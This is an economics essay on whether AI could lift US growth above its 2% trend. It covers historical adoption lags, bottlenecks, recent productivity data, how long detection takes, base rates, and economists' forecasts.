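Factories adopted electricity slowly, even though it was clearly useful. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reported that electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and that their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

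The delay had a lot to do with how factories were built. A steam engine turned one long central shaft, and belts carried the power from it to every machine. Owners often built factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the shaft. When they first bought an electric motor, many put it where the steam engine had been, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. But they had to physically reorganise their factories for this, as the technology blog survival8 (2026) explains. That often meant a new building, which made little sense while the old one was still usable. Factory productivity rose rapidly in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations.

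Jones gives a similar timescale for computers, about fifty years. Computers could not change how offices worked until there were spreadsheets, databases and people who knew how to use them.

The following table shows how much a delay matters. The first row uses Jones's 19% gain from automating cognitive work, and the second uses the larger gain if everyone moves to the remaining tasks:

| Eventual gain in output | Points added to annual growth over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
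|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 138% | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

A 19% gain that takes fifty years would be very hard to detect in the growth figures. With the larger gain, growth would still nearly double.

AI may spread faster than electricity did, because firms already have the computers and internet connections it needs. A law firm, for example, can start using it without a new building. But redesigning the work will probably take longer than buying the software, and robots need factories of their own.

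### Energy, land, rules and experiments

Some limits would remain even if AI could do all human work. Conversable Economist mentions that AI can't create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics may adapt slowly.

Trammell and Korinek estimated growth of nearly 27% a year after full automation, even though land and resources earn 5% of income. They kept that share fixed, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If land is harder to replace than that, the same formula as before sets a limit on output. If everything except land became free and the supply of land stayed fixed, output could rise at most 20-fold with a σ of 0.5, but only 2.1-fold with a σ of 0.2. Growing at the 2% trend, output would reach the first limit in about 150 years and the second in about 38. The limit would be less strict in practice because people can build upwards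 or farm more intensively.

Energy supply is easier to expand, but expanding it takes time. At 30% growth a year, output would double in less time than it usually takes to build a nuclear power station. Unless machines used electricity much more efficiently or built power stations much faster, the supply of electricity would hold growth below 30% for a while.

Regulation can require people to do tasks that machines could do. If a doctor has to sign every prescription, the number of doctors limits the number of prescriptions, however good the diagnostic software is. This limit lasts only as long as the law does, and governments would come under pressure to change the law if other countries were growing much faster.

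Adding researchers can't always make physical experiments faster. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test in patients, AI that designed it instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight. AI could save more time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, or by running many trials at once, but it can't observe the effects of a five-year treatment in less than five years. Work that can be tested in simulation, such as software, is much less affected.

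### The trend without AI

Growth might not stay at 2% without AI. Fernald and Jones estimate that if education and research effort stopped rising, the remaining sources of American growth would eventually provide less than half a percentage point a year.

Rising education adds to growth, but that contribution can end even if education levels never fall. Suppose an extra year of schooling makes a worker 7% more productive, and the average worker has one more year each decade. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. When the average stops rising, workers are as productive as before, but the 0.7 points disappear. The contribution fades gradually because young workers continue to replace less educated retirees for decades after young people's schooling levels off.

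In the long run, research effort depends on population. The United Nations projects that world population will peak in the 2080s. Countries can still train a larger share of their people as researchers, and China and India have a lot of room to do so, but that share can't rise forever.

The idea-production equation shows what might follow. In this table, technology improves by 2% a year at the start, and research gets harder at the rate that Jones and Tonetti assume (λ is 1 and β is 3):

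| Number of researchers | Technology after 50 years, compared with today | Growth after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 6% a year | 2.7 times | 2% |
| Grows by 2% a year | 1.8 times | 0.9% |
| Stays constant | 1.6 times | 0.5% |
| Falls by 1% a year | 1.5 times | 0.4% |

In the last row, technology never even doubles, no matter how long people wait. It approaches a ceiling of 1.9 times today's level.

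Robert Gordon forecast that income per person would grow by 0.9% a year. He assumed that output per hour would grow by 1.3% a year and that four "headwinds" would reduce what most people gained from it: an ageing population, stagnating education, rising inequality and government debt. He thought innovation had already slowed in the 1970s, and his forecast did not depend on falling research productivity.

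In Gordon's forecast, only ageing and education directly reduce average income. When more people retire, the average person works fewer hours, which explains the gap between 1.3% and 0.9%. The 1.3% already includes weaker gains from schooling. Inequality and debt affect who gets the income, so a forecaster of GDP per person should leave them out. Gordon expected incomes to grow by only 0.4% a year for the bottom 99% of Americans, and by 0.2% after taxes and benefits.

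Gordon's forecast has been too low since 2013, but the demographic part of his argument still applies. AI could replace the missing researchers. Based on the equation, total research effort would have to grow by 6% a year to keep technology improving by 2% a year. If the number of human researchers stays constant, after fifty years AI would have to do about 19 times as much research as all of today's human researchers, just to prevent a slowdown.

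By Trammell and Korinek's estimates, computing capacity would be enough for this within a few years if AI became as capable and efficient as a human researcher. The idea that AI will merely offset the decline therefore depends on AI helping people with research for a long time without replacing them.

AI could also be contributing a lot even if growth stays at 2%. If growth would otherwise have fallen to 1.1% a year, and Jones's 19% gain, spread over twenty years, added 0.9 points a year, income would stay on its old trend line and AI would supply almost half of the growth.

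## Do the figures since 2023 show a break?

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, American income per person has grown at almost exactly the trend rate. According to the World Bank, it rose 2.0% in 2023 and 1.8% in 2024. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, year-over-year growth in the five quarters from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 ranged from 1.6% to 2.3% and averaged 1.9%.

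The last of those readings, 1.8%, is out of date. In late November the bureau raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). The revision lifts growth in income per person over the year to roughly 2.0%. The GDP figures are annual rates, which show how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Output rose by about 1.1% during the quarter itself.

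Output per hour looks more like a break. The table compares the years since 2023 with the slow period before them and with the boom around the turn of the century. The middle row comes from the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). For TFP, the table compares recent figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics with Jones's averages for earlier years.

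| Growth per year | Boom | Slow period | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | 2.3% (1995–2004) | 1.2% (2004–2022) | 1.9% (to 2024) |
| Output per hour, business sector | 3.3% (1996–2004) | 1.5% (2005–2022) | 2.5% (to mid-2026) |
| TFP, private business | 1.1% (1990–2003) | 0.6% (after 2003) | 1.3% (to 2025) |

All three rates have gone up, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the starting year. TFP fell by 1.1% in 2022, and the recovery from that fall raises any average that begins in 2023. With 2022 included, TFP has grown by only 0.7% a year. Its growth has also slowed each year since 2023, from 1.6% to 1.5% and then 0.8%.

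The same problem affects income. *U.S. Economic Growth*, a seminar handout by Motahar (2025), gives income growth per person of 2.48% a year for 2021–25, about twice the 1.20% of the decade before. But that decade ends in the pandemic slump, and the next five years begin with the rebound. From 2019, before the pandemic, to 2024, the World Bank series grows by 1.8% a year.

The rise in output per hour holds up better under this check. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports from official data that it grew by 2.2% a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. A gain of 0.7 percentage points is large enough to take seriously, though nearly half of the later period came before ChatGPT's release.

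### What raised output per hour

Workers can produce more per hour because they have more or better equipment, because firms use their staff and machines more intensively, or because firms have found better methods. Growth accounting separates these:

growth of output per hour = contribution of equipment and skills + change in utilisation + adjusted TFP growth.

Utilisation is how hard firms work the people and machines they already have. A restaurant that fills its empty tables serves more meals per hour without any new idea.

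The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series breaks down growth in output per hour each quarter. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, output per hour grew at an average annual rate of 2.0%. Equipment and skills contributed about 0.9 points and higher utilisation 1.5 points, while TFP adjusted for utilisation fell by 0.4%. By this estimate, most of the year's gain came from firms using their existing equipment and workers more intensively, and they can't keep raising that intensity forever.

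These estimates are unreliable over a single year because economists have to infer utilisation, which they can't observe directly. The figures also seem to predate an upward revision to second-quarter output, which would make the fall in adjusted TFP smaller. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the official annual source, shows TFP growing by 0.8% in 2025, with output up 2.6% and combined capital and labour up 1.7% (figures are rounded).

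Measurement errors could also explain some of the rise in output per hour. If official surveys miss some of the hours that recent immigrants work, while sales figures include what they produce, measured productivity will be too high. Missing an additional 1% of hours over three years would add about 0.3 points to measured annual productivity growth.

Labour productivity and TFP both grew in 2025, so Fortune (2026) overstates the conflict when it describes them as pointing in completely opposite directions. The gap between them still matters for whether AI deserves credit, because TFP should eventually rise if AI made firms more efficient. It might not rise straight away, because staff who spend their time redesigning the firm's work produce less that statisticians can count. Also, when a firm pays the full value of its AI software, the software's contribution counts as capital rather than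 TFP.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Abdelrahman and Foerster, uses a regime-switching model to test whether either measure has moved into a high-growth period. The model assumes that growth varies around one of several averages and estimates the probability that each one currently applies. Abdelrahman and Foerster find no strong evidence of a shift yet in either measure, but they are cautiously optimistic because the signals were similarly mixed early in the 1990s surge.

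A simplified calculation shows why three and a half years of good growth don't settle whether productivity has moved to a faster regime. Suppose that annual productivity growth averages 1.5% in the slow regime and 3.3% in the fast one, that growth in a single year typically differs from the average by 1.5 percentage points, and that the initial probability of the fast regime is 10%. Growth of 2.5% over those years should raise that probability to only about 13%, because 2.5% is almost halfway between the two averages. If growth had been 3.3%, the probability would be 58%.

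### Building data centres and using them

Spending on AI can affect GDP twice. A data centre counts as investment while a company builds and equips it. Any productivity gain comes later, when other firms use the computers to produce more, and it may not come at all.

The investment is growing fast. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, spending on information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and spending on software at 9.6%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Both categories include a lot of spending unrelated to AI. If the equipment makes up about 2% of GDP, a plausible round number, its growth contributes about 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth. Software at the same share would add about 0.2 points.

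Subtracting imports removes much of that gain. Suppose an American company buys a server from Taiwan for $1 million. Investment rises by $1 million and so do imports, which statisticians subtract because the server wasn't made in the United States. The net effect on GDP is zero until the company uses the server to produce something. Imports of all kinds took 2.58 points off growth in the third quarter, according to Khaleej Times. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, therefore concludes that a slowdown in technology investment "wouldn't be a disaster", because imports would fall too.

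Growth in the second quarter came from more ordinary sources. GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2%. Consumer spending contributed 2.5 percentage points, all investment 0.8 and exports 0.5, before subtracting imports (Financial Express, *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*, 2026). By industry, the information sector, which includes software and data processing, contributed 0.52 points, slightly less than real estate.

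Investment is also limited as a source of lasting growth because it adds to the growth rate only while spending keeps rising. Equipment spending that starts at 2% of GDP and grows by 37% a year, in an economy growing by 3%, would take up more than 8% of GDP after five years and over a third after ten. At some point the boom has to slow, and its contribution to growth then shrinks or turns negative, even if every data centre stays in use.

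Estimates of the gains to firms that use AI are much less direct. Acemoglu calculated a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points of TFP growth a year, while Aghion and Bunel used different inputs and got 0.7. Neither figure comes from observed national productivity. Annual TFP growth has ranged from −1.1% to 3.9% since 2021, so we can't yet tell from the official figures which estimate is closer. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, thinks that software investment may be starting to raise output per hour, but it also points to the slowdown in TFP in 2025.

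### How long a break takes to detect

Growth varies so much from year to year that even a large improvement takes a long time to confirm. If annual growth has a standard deviation of σ, the average over n years has a standard error of σ/√n. A rise of d points stands two standard errors above the old trend when

d = 2σ/√n, or n = (2σ/d)².

On the World Bank figures from 1960 to 2024, growth in American income per person has a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Since 1985 it has been 1.7, even with the financial crisis and the pandemic included. The waiting times are:

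| Lasting rise in growth | Years to detect, σ = 2.0 | Years to detect, σ = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points (2% to 2.5%) | 64 | 46 |
| 1 point (2% to 3%) | 16 | 12 |
| 2 points (2% to 4%) | 4 | 3 |
| 8 points (2% to 10%) | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a change could take longer than these estimates, because random variation can hide it. If the underlying growth rate has risen by one percentage point, the average after sixteen years has a 50% chance of crossing the two-standard-error threshold. It takes about 32 years for that chance to reach 80%.

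Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, so each new year provides less new information than the formula assumes. The correlation between one year's growth and the next has been about 0.17 since 1960, which raises the sixteen years to about 23. Wikiversity's *US Gross Domestic Product (GDP) per capita* finds a correlation of 0.29 since 1790, which would raise them to 29. Quarterly data don't help much, because they divide the same years into shorter, noisier periods.

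By this test, the dot-com boom did not count as a break in income growth. Income per person grew by 3.1% a year from 1995 to 2000, which was 1.1 points above trend but only about 1.2 standard errors over a five-year period. Growth then fell. Strategists at the investment company BlackRock charted growth back to 1870, and according to a Reuters column republished by Zawya, the 1990s were one of only two notable periods above trend outside the Second World War. A forecaster who waited for statistical proof would have missed the boom, and one who extrapolated it would have predicted far too much growth for the next decade.

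Explosive growth would stand out in the figures. A year of 10% growth would be four standard deviations above the trend, and no year since 1960 comes close. The main alternative explanation to rule out would be a rebound like the one in 2021.

Revisions further delay the detection of smaller changes. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) release in August put second-quarter productivity growth at an annual rate of 1.4%, which had been revised to 2.1% by November. According to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish newspaper report, the bureau also revised annual growth to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. A one-point acceleration would not be much larger than the 0.7-point revision to the second-quarter figure.

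### Nordhaus's tests

Growth is a slow indicator, so the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for changes that should come before or alongside a growth explosion. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he used "singularity" for the point after which computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply. In his model, a singularity depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution between information and other inputs.

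If that elasticity is above 1, computing's share of income rises as computing gets cheaper. A fast-growing input with a rising share raises growth across the whole economy, and eventually capital earns nearly all income. So an approaching singularity should be visible in income shares as well as in productivity.

Three of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity are especially useful here. Productivity growth should accelerate, capital's share of income rise, and information technology become a larger part of the capital stock. He found no acceleration in productivity. The other two measures were moving in the right direction, but so slowly that he put any singularity many decades away.

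The recent figures look somewhat more favourable to a break on all three tests, but they do not clearly pass them. Output per hour is growing faster, but TFP growth has fallen since 2023. A single rise from 1.5% to 2.5%, which is still below the rate of the dot-com years, is not enough to support a model in which growth keeps accelerating.

Labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune. This is the strongest of the three signs. But capital's share can rise for other reasons, such as companies gaining the power to charge higher prices or equipment wearing out sooner. A chip that lasts five years has to earn back its cost much faster than a building that lasts fifty, so a shift from buildings to chips raises capital's share of gross output even if investors end up no richer.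 Even if labour's share fell by a full percentage point every year, far faster than it has fallen since 1950, it would take 33 years to reach 20%.

The boom in equipment spending suggests that information technology's share of the capital stock is growing. Indeed Hiring Lab reports from official data that software investment grew by 11.1% a year from 2019 to 2024, faster than investment in any other type of asset. However, Nordhaus's mechanism also requires information technology to earn a larger share of income. Computers' share of business income had fallen to about 3.0% in the most recent years that Jones and Tonetti cover. That share should rise if the new data centres earn good returns. If they don't, investors will seem to have wrongly counted on a high elasticity.

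### Adoption, revenue and automated research

Early indicators of AI's effect respond faster than GDP, but each measures something other than growth. Adoption figures count the firms that use AI, not how much work they give it. If AI makes the firms using it 5% more productive, and their share of the economy goes from 20% to 40%, output gets a one-time increase of 1%. Doubling again to 80% adds another 2%, and after that adoption can rise little more. Further growth would have to come from better AI or from firms handing over more tasks, which adoption figures don't measure.

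According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats software investment as a proxy for AI adoption. The proxy is loose because the 11.1% growth rate covers payroll systems and office programs as well as AI, and more than half of the period it measures came before the release of ChatGPT. According to the San Francisco Fed (2026), the new models' accessible, humanlike interface led people and businesses to try AI. Trying AI is much easier than rebuilding a firm around it, so early adoption could easily outpace productivity gains.

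Revenue is more informative because paying customers presumably expect to gain at least as much as they spend. At the end of 2025, the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was running at only around a tenth of a percent of American GDP. To add a percentage point to annual growth through their own output, AI companies would have to increase that output by about $300 billion in a single year, ten times their entire revenue at the time. Their revenue would have to rise by even more, because part of it pays for chips and electricity that other companies produce, and part comes from customers abroad.

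AI's economic effect could be larger than its revenue. A firm might pay $1 million for AI that saves it $5 million, and most of the benefit would appear in that firm's industry. But revenue should still give some warning of a break. If it kept growing almost fivefold a year, as it did in 2025, it would exceed 2% of American GDP by the end of 2027, and AI would be easy to see in the national accounts even if it didn't raise productivity in other industries. If revenue stalled, a near-term break would be less likely, unless it stalled because prices were falling while usage still rose quickly.

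Measures of automated research bear most directly on the feedback that could make growth accelerate. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This is a stricter test than asking programmers how much faster they work. Anthropic's engineers had put their own productivity gain at about four times, and the two findings are compatible if AI speeds up only part of the process. When a share f of the work becomes four times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

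1 / (1 − f + f/4).

This reaches 2 only when f is two-thirds. So engineers could be right about a fourfold gain in programming even if experiments, decisions and waiting for computers limit the company's overall progress to less than twice its former pace.

Even without a doubling, AI could have had a substantial effect, such as making progress 50% faster than it would have been. Anthropic is also judging its own work, and it has to guess how fast it would have advanced without AI while its staff and computing power were growing. A sustained doubling would be early evidence that AI can speed up the discovery of better AI, but it wouldn't imply a particular rate of GDP growth.

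## How much weight should a forecaster give to a break?

Confirming a modest break could take decades of growth data, so anyone who forecasts income today has to put a probability on one. The forecast then becomes a mixture of two cases, one where growth stays on the 2% trend throughout the period and one where it leaves the trend. The forecaster has to estimate the chance of the second case and guess how fast the economy would grow in it.

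### Base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. American growth has stayed near its trend for 150 years, and a plain frequency of zero would make a break impossible, which can't be right. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance of a break, and that before looking at the record we consider every value of that chance from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After n years without a break, the probability of getting through m more years without one is

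(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

With n at 150 and m at 25, the chance of no break in the next 25 years is 151/176, or 86%, so the chance of a break is 14%. The result hardly depends on how we divide up the time. Six 25-year periods without a break give a 1/8 chance, or 12.5%, of a break in the seventh.

The choice of record matters much more. World growth has had two large breaks in roughly 10,000 years, farming and industrialisation, which implies a 0.5% chance of another in any 25 years. We can also count doublings of world output instead of years. On Hanson's figures, output has doubled about 27 times since the start of hunting, with the same two breaks. If it grows by 3% a year, it will double about once in the next 25 years, which makes the chance of a break 8%.

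| What the forecaster counts | Breaks so far | Chance in the next 25 years, plain frequency | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| American years since 1870 | 0 in 150 | 0% | 14% |
| American years since 1800 | 1 in 225 | 11% | 19% |
| Years since farming began | 2 in about 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Doublings of world output | 2 in about 27 | 8% | 11% |
| Research done since 1870 | 0 | 0% | 63% |

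(The break in the second row is the rise in American growth from about 1% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century.)

The last row assumes that research effort grows by 4% a year. The next 25 years would then contain 1.7 times as much research as all the years before them, so the record without a break is short when measured by research. But a forecaster who used this measure in 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 would have put the chance of a break in the next 25 years above 60% each time, and the 2% trend continued each time.

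Each way of counting implies a different assumption about what causes breaks. If we count years, we assume that a year in a Neolithic village is as likely to produce a break as a year with millions of researchers at work. If we count doublings of the economy, we assume that breaks come with economic change. One break every 13 or so doublings then means one every 12,000 years for a farming economy and one every 300 years for an economy that doubles every 23 years. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the choice of reference class, and two breaks are far too few to show which choice is right.

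In 1895, after 25 years of steady growth, Laplace's rule would have given a 49% chance of a break by 1920, which is far too high for anyone who knew how rarely growth had changed before. The rule also ignores a break's size and direction. The United States has had neither a lasting collapse nor a decade of 30% growth since 1870, so the rule gives each a 14% chance over the next 25 years. Philippon's mixed model, with its 0.5 to 1% yearly chance of a new general-purpose technology, implies a similar 12 to 22% over 25 years, but he has in mind changes on the scale of electrification. A 14% chance seems too high as a starting point for explosive growth.

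### What evidence about AI should change

A forecaster can update a base rate with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose recent AI progress was three times as likely in a world heading for a break as in one where growth stays on trend, a likelihood ratio of 3. A forecaster who started with a 14% chance of a break, or odds of about 1 to 6, moves to odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. A forecaster who started at 0.5% moves to 1.5%. The reference class still matters a great deal, and it would take much stronger evidence to bring the two estimates close together.

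Impressive evidence can have a low likelihood ratio. Computing got much cheaper for fifty years while the growth rate stayed the same, so another fall in its price should barely change the odds. Machines that finish long research projects without help would count for more, because no such machines existed during the period used to estimate the trend. Benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and automated programming all rise when models improve, so multiplying a separate ratio for each would overstate the evidence by counting the same improvement several times.

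It often helps to split the probability into two parts:

chance of a break from AI = chance that machines can do nearly all work × chance of a break if they can.

News about AI mostly changes the probability that advanced AI arrives. The probability that it then causes a break in growth depends on bottlenecks, adoption and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, rates the first probability high and the second very low. He expects artificial general intelligence in his lifetime, but thinks explosive growth would require data centres that need no time for permits and businesses that switch to new methods at once. Those conditions are stricter than necessary, because slow permits and slow firms can delay a break without preventing it.

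He also quotes a better objection from the economist Matt Clancy. Ten years of 20% growth would squeeze about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade, and economists didn't build their growth models to explain change that fast. The further a model is taken from the conditions it was built for, the more likely it is that a previously harmless simplification will start to matter. That is a reason to distrust confident predictions of such growth based on these models, but it doesn't justify confidently ruling it out.

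For example, a 50% chance that such machines arrive within 25 years and a 20% chance of a break if they do would give a 10% chance of both.

### Median and mean

Suppose, then, that there is a 90% chance of 2% growth for the next 25 years, which would multiply income by 1.64. In the other 10% of cases, growth is 2% for fifteen years and 20% for the last ten, which would multiply income by 8.33. Median income rises 1.6-fold, exactly as it would with no chance of a break. Mean income rises by

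0.9 × 1.64 + 0.1 × 8.33 = 2.31,

or 2.3-fold. The next table varies the chance of a break and the growth rate after it:

| Chance of a break | Median income | Mean income, 20% growth after the break | Mean income, 30% growth after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 14% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4.0 times |
| 25% | 1.6 times | 3.3 times | 5.9 times |

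The median forecast doesn't change until the chance of a break passes 50%. Someone who considers a break almost impossible and someone who gives it a 40% chance can therefore publish the same median, and readers may think they agree. The mean, by contrast, is very sensitive to growth after the break, which forecasters know least about. It can also describe an outcome that no scenario produces, as with the 2.3-fold rise in this example.

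"Expected growth" can mean either the mean of the possible growth rates or the growth rate that would produce the mean income. The path with the break averages 8.9% a year over the 25 years, which makes the first figure 2.7% a year and the second 3.4%. A forecaster who publishes one number should say which it is.

The right number depends on what the user loses by being wrong. If a budget office promised pensions based on mean income, income would turn out 29% lower than planned nine times out of ten, so the median is safer for that purpose. Both figures are nearly useless to an agency that wants to prepare for mass unemployment or a sudden shift in military power, because it is concerned only with what happens in the 10% case.

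Climate policy also needs the full distribution. Richer countries use more energy but can also spend more on cutting emissions and adapting to the damage. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* puts the relevant horizon at roughly 300 years. American government estimates from 2010 onwards relied on five economic scenarios that ended in 2100, and critics objected that five did not cover the uncertainty about output, population and emissions.

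### Official projections

Official forecasters mostly expect growth at or below the trend. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects nine projections of growth in total American GDP from government agencies, international organisations and private forecasters. Eight of them lie between 1.9% and 2.1% a year for 2025–2029, while the White House budget office projects 2.8%.

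Only two of the nine projections extend to 2045–2049, and they give total GDP growth of 1.3% and 1.6% a year. Even if the American population stopped growing, income per person would grow by no more than 1.6% a year. Both projections are therefore lower than a simple extrapolation of the 2% trend, and neither contains a break.

Some agencies publish several paths. The Social Security Administration, for example, makes intermediate, low-cost and high-cost versions of its 75-year projections. Scenarios are useful for testing a budget, but they have no probabilities unless someone assigns them.

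### Statistical intervals

Economists can also estimate from past data how far long-run growth might stray. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, use GDP per person in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. They first remove recessions and other movements shorter than about 15 years. They then describe each country's income as

log income = common trend + the country's own position,

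where the common trend follows the average of the rich countries and its growth rate can drift over time. A country's own position can drift too, but tends to return very slowly to a long-run average.

For the United States, average growth has a 67% chance of falling between 0.6% and 2.7% a year over fifty years, and between 0.7% and 2.6% over a hundred. Income would then be 1.3 to 3.8 times its starting level after fifty years and 2 to 13 times after a hundred. The range of average growth rates is slightly narrower over the longer period because good and bad decades partly cancel out.

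These intervals depend on an assumption that the data can barely test. Müller and colleagues had to choose in advance how much the trend growth rate is likely to drift, and more than a century of data barely changed their estimate. When they allow for more drift, the interval widens. The central forecast also falls, because growth in rich countries had been slowing for 25 years by the end of the sample. In the journal version, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) also stress how wide the uncertainty is after a hundred years.

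*Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compares a statistical method with a survey of experts. It puts median growth in global income per person between 2010 and 2100 at 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Growth one standard deviation below the median would make the world 2.4 times as rich by 2100, while growth one standard deviation above would make it 17 times as rich. Both methods give much more uncertainty than climate studies had assumed.

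Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested whether such intervals from six simpler models contain the actual outcome as often as they should. They used about 150 years of data, including income per person in 17 rich countries. With at least 48 years of data, they used each model to calculate a 68% interval for average growth over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. For series like income growth, a model in which each year's growth depends partly on the previous year's did reasonably well at the two shorter horizons. Half of its success rates were between 61% and 80% at 10 years, and between 53% and 78% at 25 years. None of the six models was well calibrated at 50 years.

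The fifty-year result is hard to interpret because the test period, 1919 to 2020, has room for only two separate fifty-year stretches per country, so in practice nobody knows how reliable a fifty-year interval is.

A wide interval does not by itself account for AI. Ten years of 20% growth in an otherwise ordinary half-century would give average growth of 5.4% a year. If the American distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the 2019 model puts the chance of an average that high at well under 1%. The model's estimate of how much growth varies is based on a century without machines that could replace researchers, so a forecaster who takes such machines seriously has to add the chance of their arrival separately.

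### Estimates of AI's contribution

Forecasts of what AI will add to growth differ by a factor of several hundred. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 estimates that appeared between March 2023 and September 2025, from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. Besides Acemoglu's estimate and Epoch AI's GATE model, they include work by the bank Goldman Sachs, the OECD, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and two groups of academic economists, Korinek and Suh and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. A selection shows how little the entries have in common:

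| Estimate | Points listed | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | American TFP over ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | American productivity and GDP to 2035 |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | Output per worker or hour in countries with high exposure to AI |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | American labour productivity for ten years after wide adoption |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | Productivity, including faster innovation |
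| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | Total growth with full automation within 20 years |
| GATE, 2025 | 30 | Total world growth by 2035 |

The collection's column heading is "annual excess growth", but in Cunningham's own summaries the last two entries are total growth rates. Subtracting ordinary growth leaves roughly 16 and 27 percentage points. GATE's 30% isn't quite a forecast either, since its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

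No estimate in the collection falls between 2.8 and 18 points, because the low and high estimates describe different scenarios. Most of the low ones cover the effects of firms adopting AI roughly as it is now, while the two highest assume that machines will do everything. An average of the 14 would represent nobody's view. The estimates also aren't independent, because those from the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund reuse Acemoglu's framework, and one from the Bank for International Settlements takes its productivity assumption from Goldman Sachs and Baily's group.

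### Surveys of economists and AI experts

A survey can avoid this problem by asking everyone about the same AI capabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues gave three descriptions of AI in 2030 to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) and 401 members of the public. In the "rapid" description, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, can shorten years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. The descriptions cover what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

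Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters a little under 13%. Here are the median forecasts for yearly growth in total American GDP between 2045 and 2049:

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Typical 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
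| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is almost exactly the 2% trend in income per person plus population growth of about half a percent. Even the AI experts gave a median forecast far below explosive growth when asked to assume that machines would outperform people at most things by 2030.

Some of this comes from using medians, which don't show how likely very high growth is. The economists' combined distribution for the rapid scenario has a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% in the late 2040s. They gave the scenario itself a 14% chance, so the overall chance of such growth is about 1.4%, plus some allowance for rapid progress that comes after 2030. The survey provides little information about higher growth because the analysis capped the combined distributions at 10% a year, although some experts' forecasts were well above that.

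*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, gives economists' reasons for expecting so little growth from such capable machines. They pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to affect the economy, to ageing and political conflict, and to shortages of chips and power. Several doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

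The argument from precedent is another form of trend forecast. A forecaster who starts from a base rate and then lowers it because economists expect little change is partly counting the same 150 years of evidence twice.

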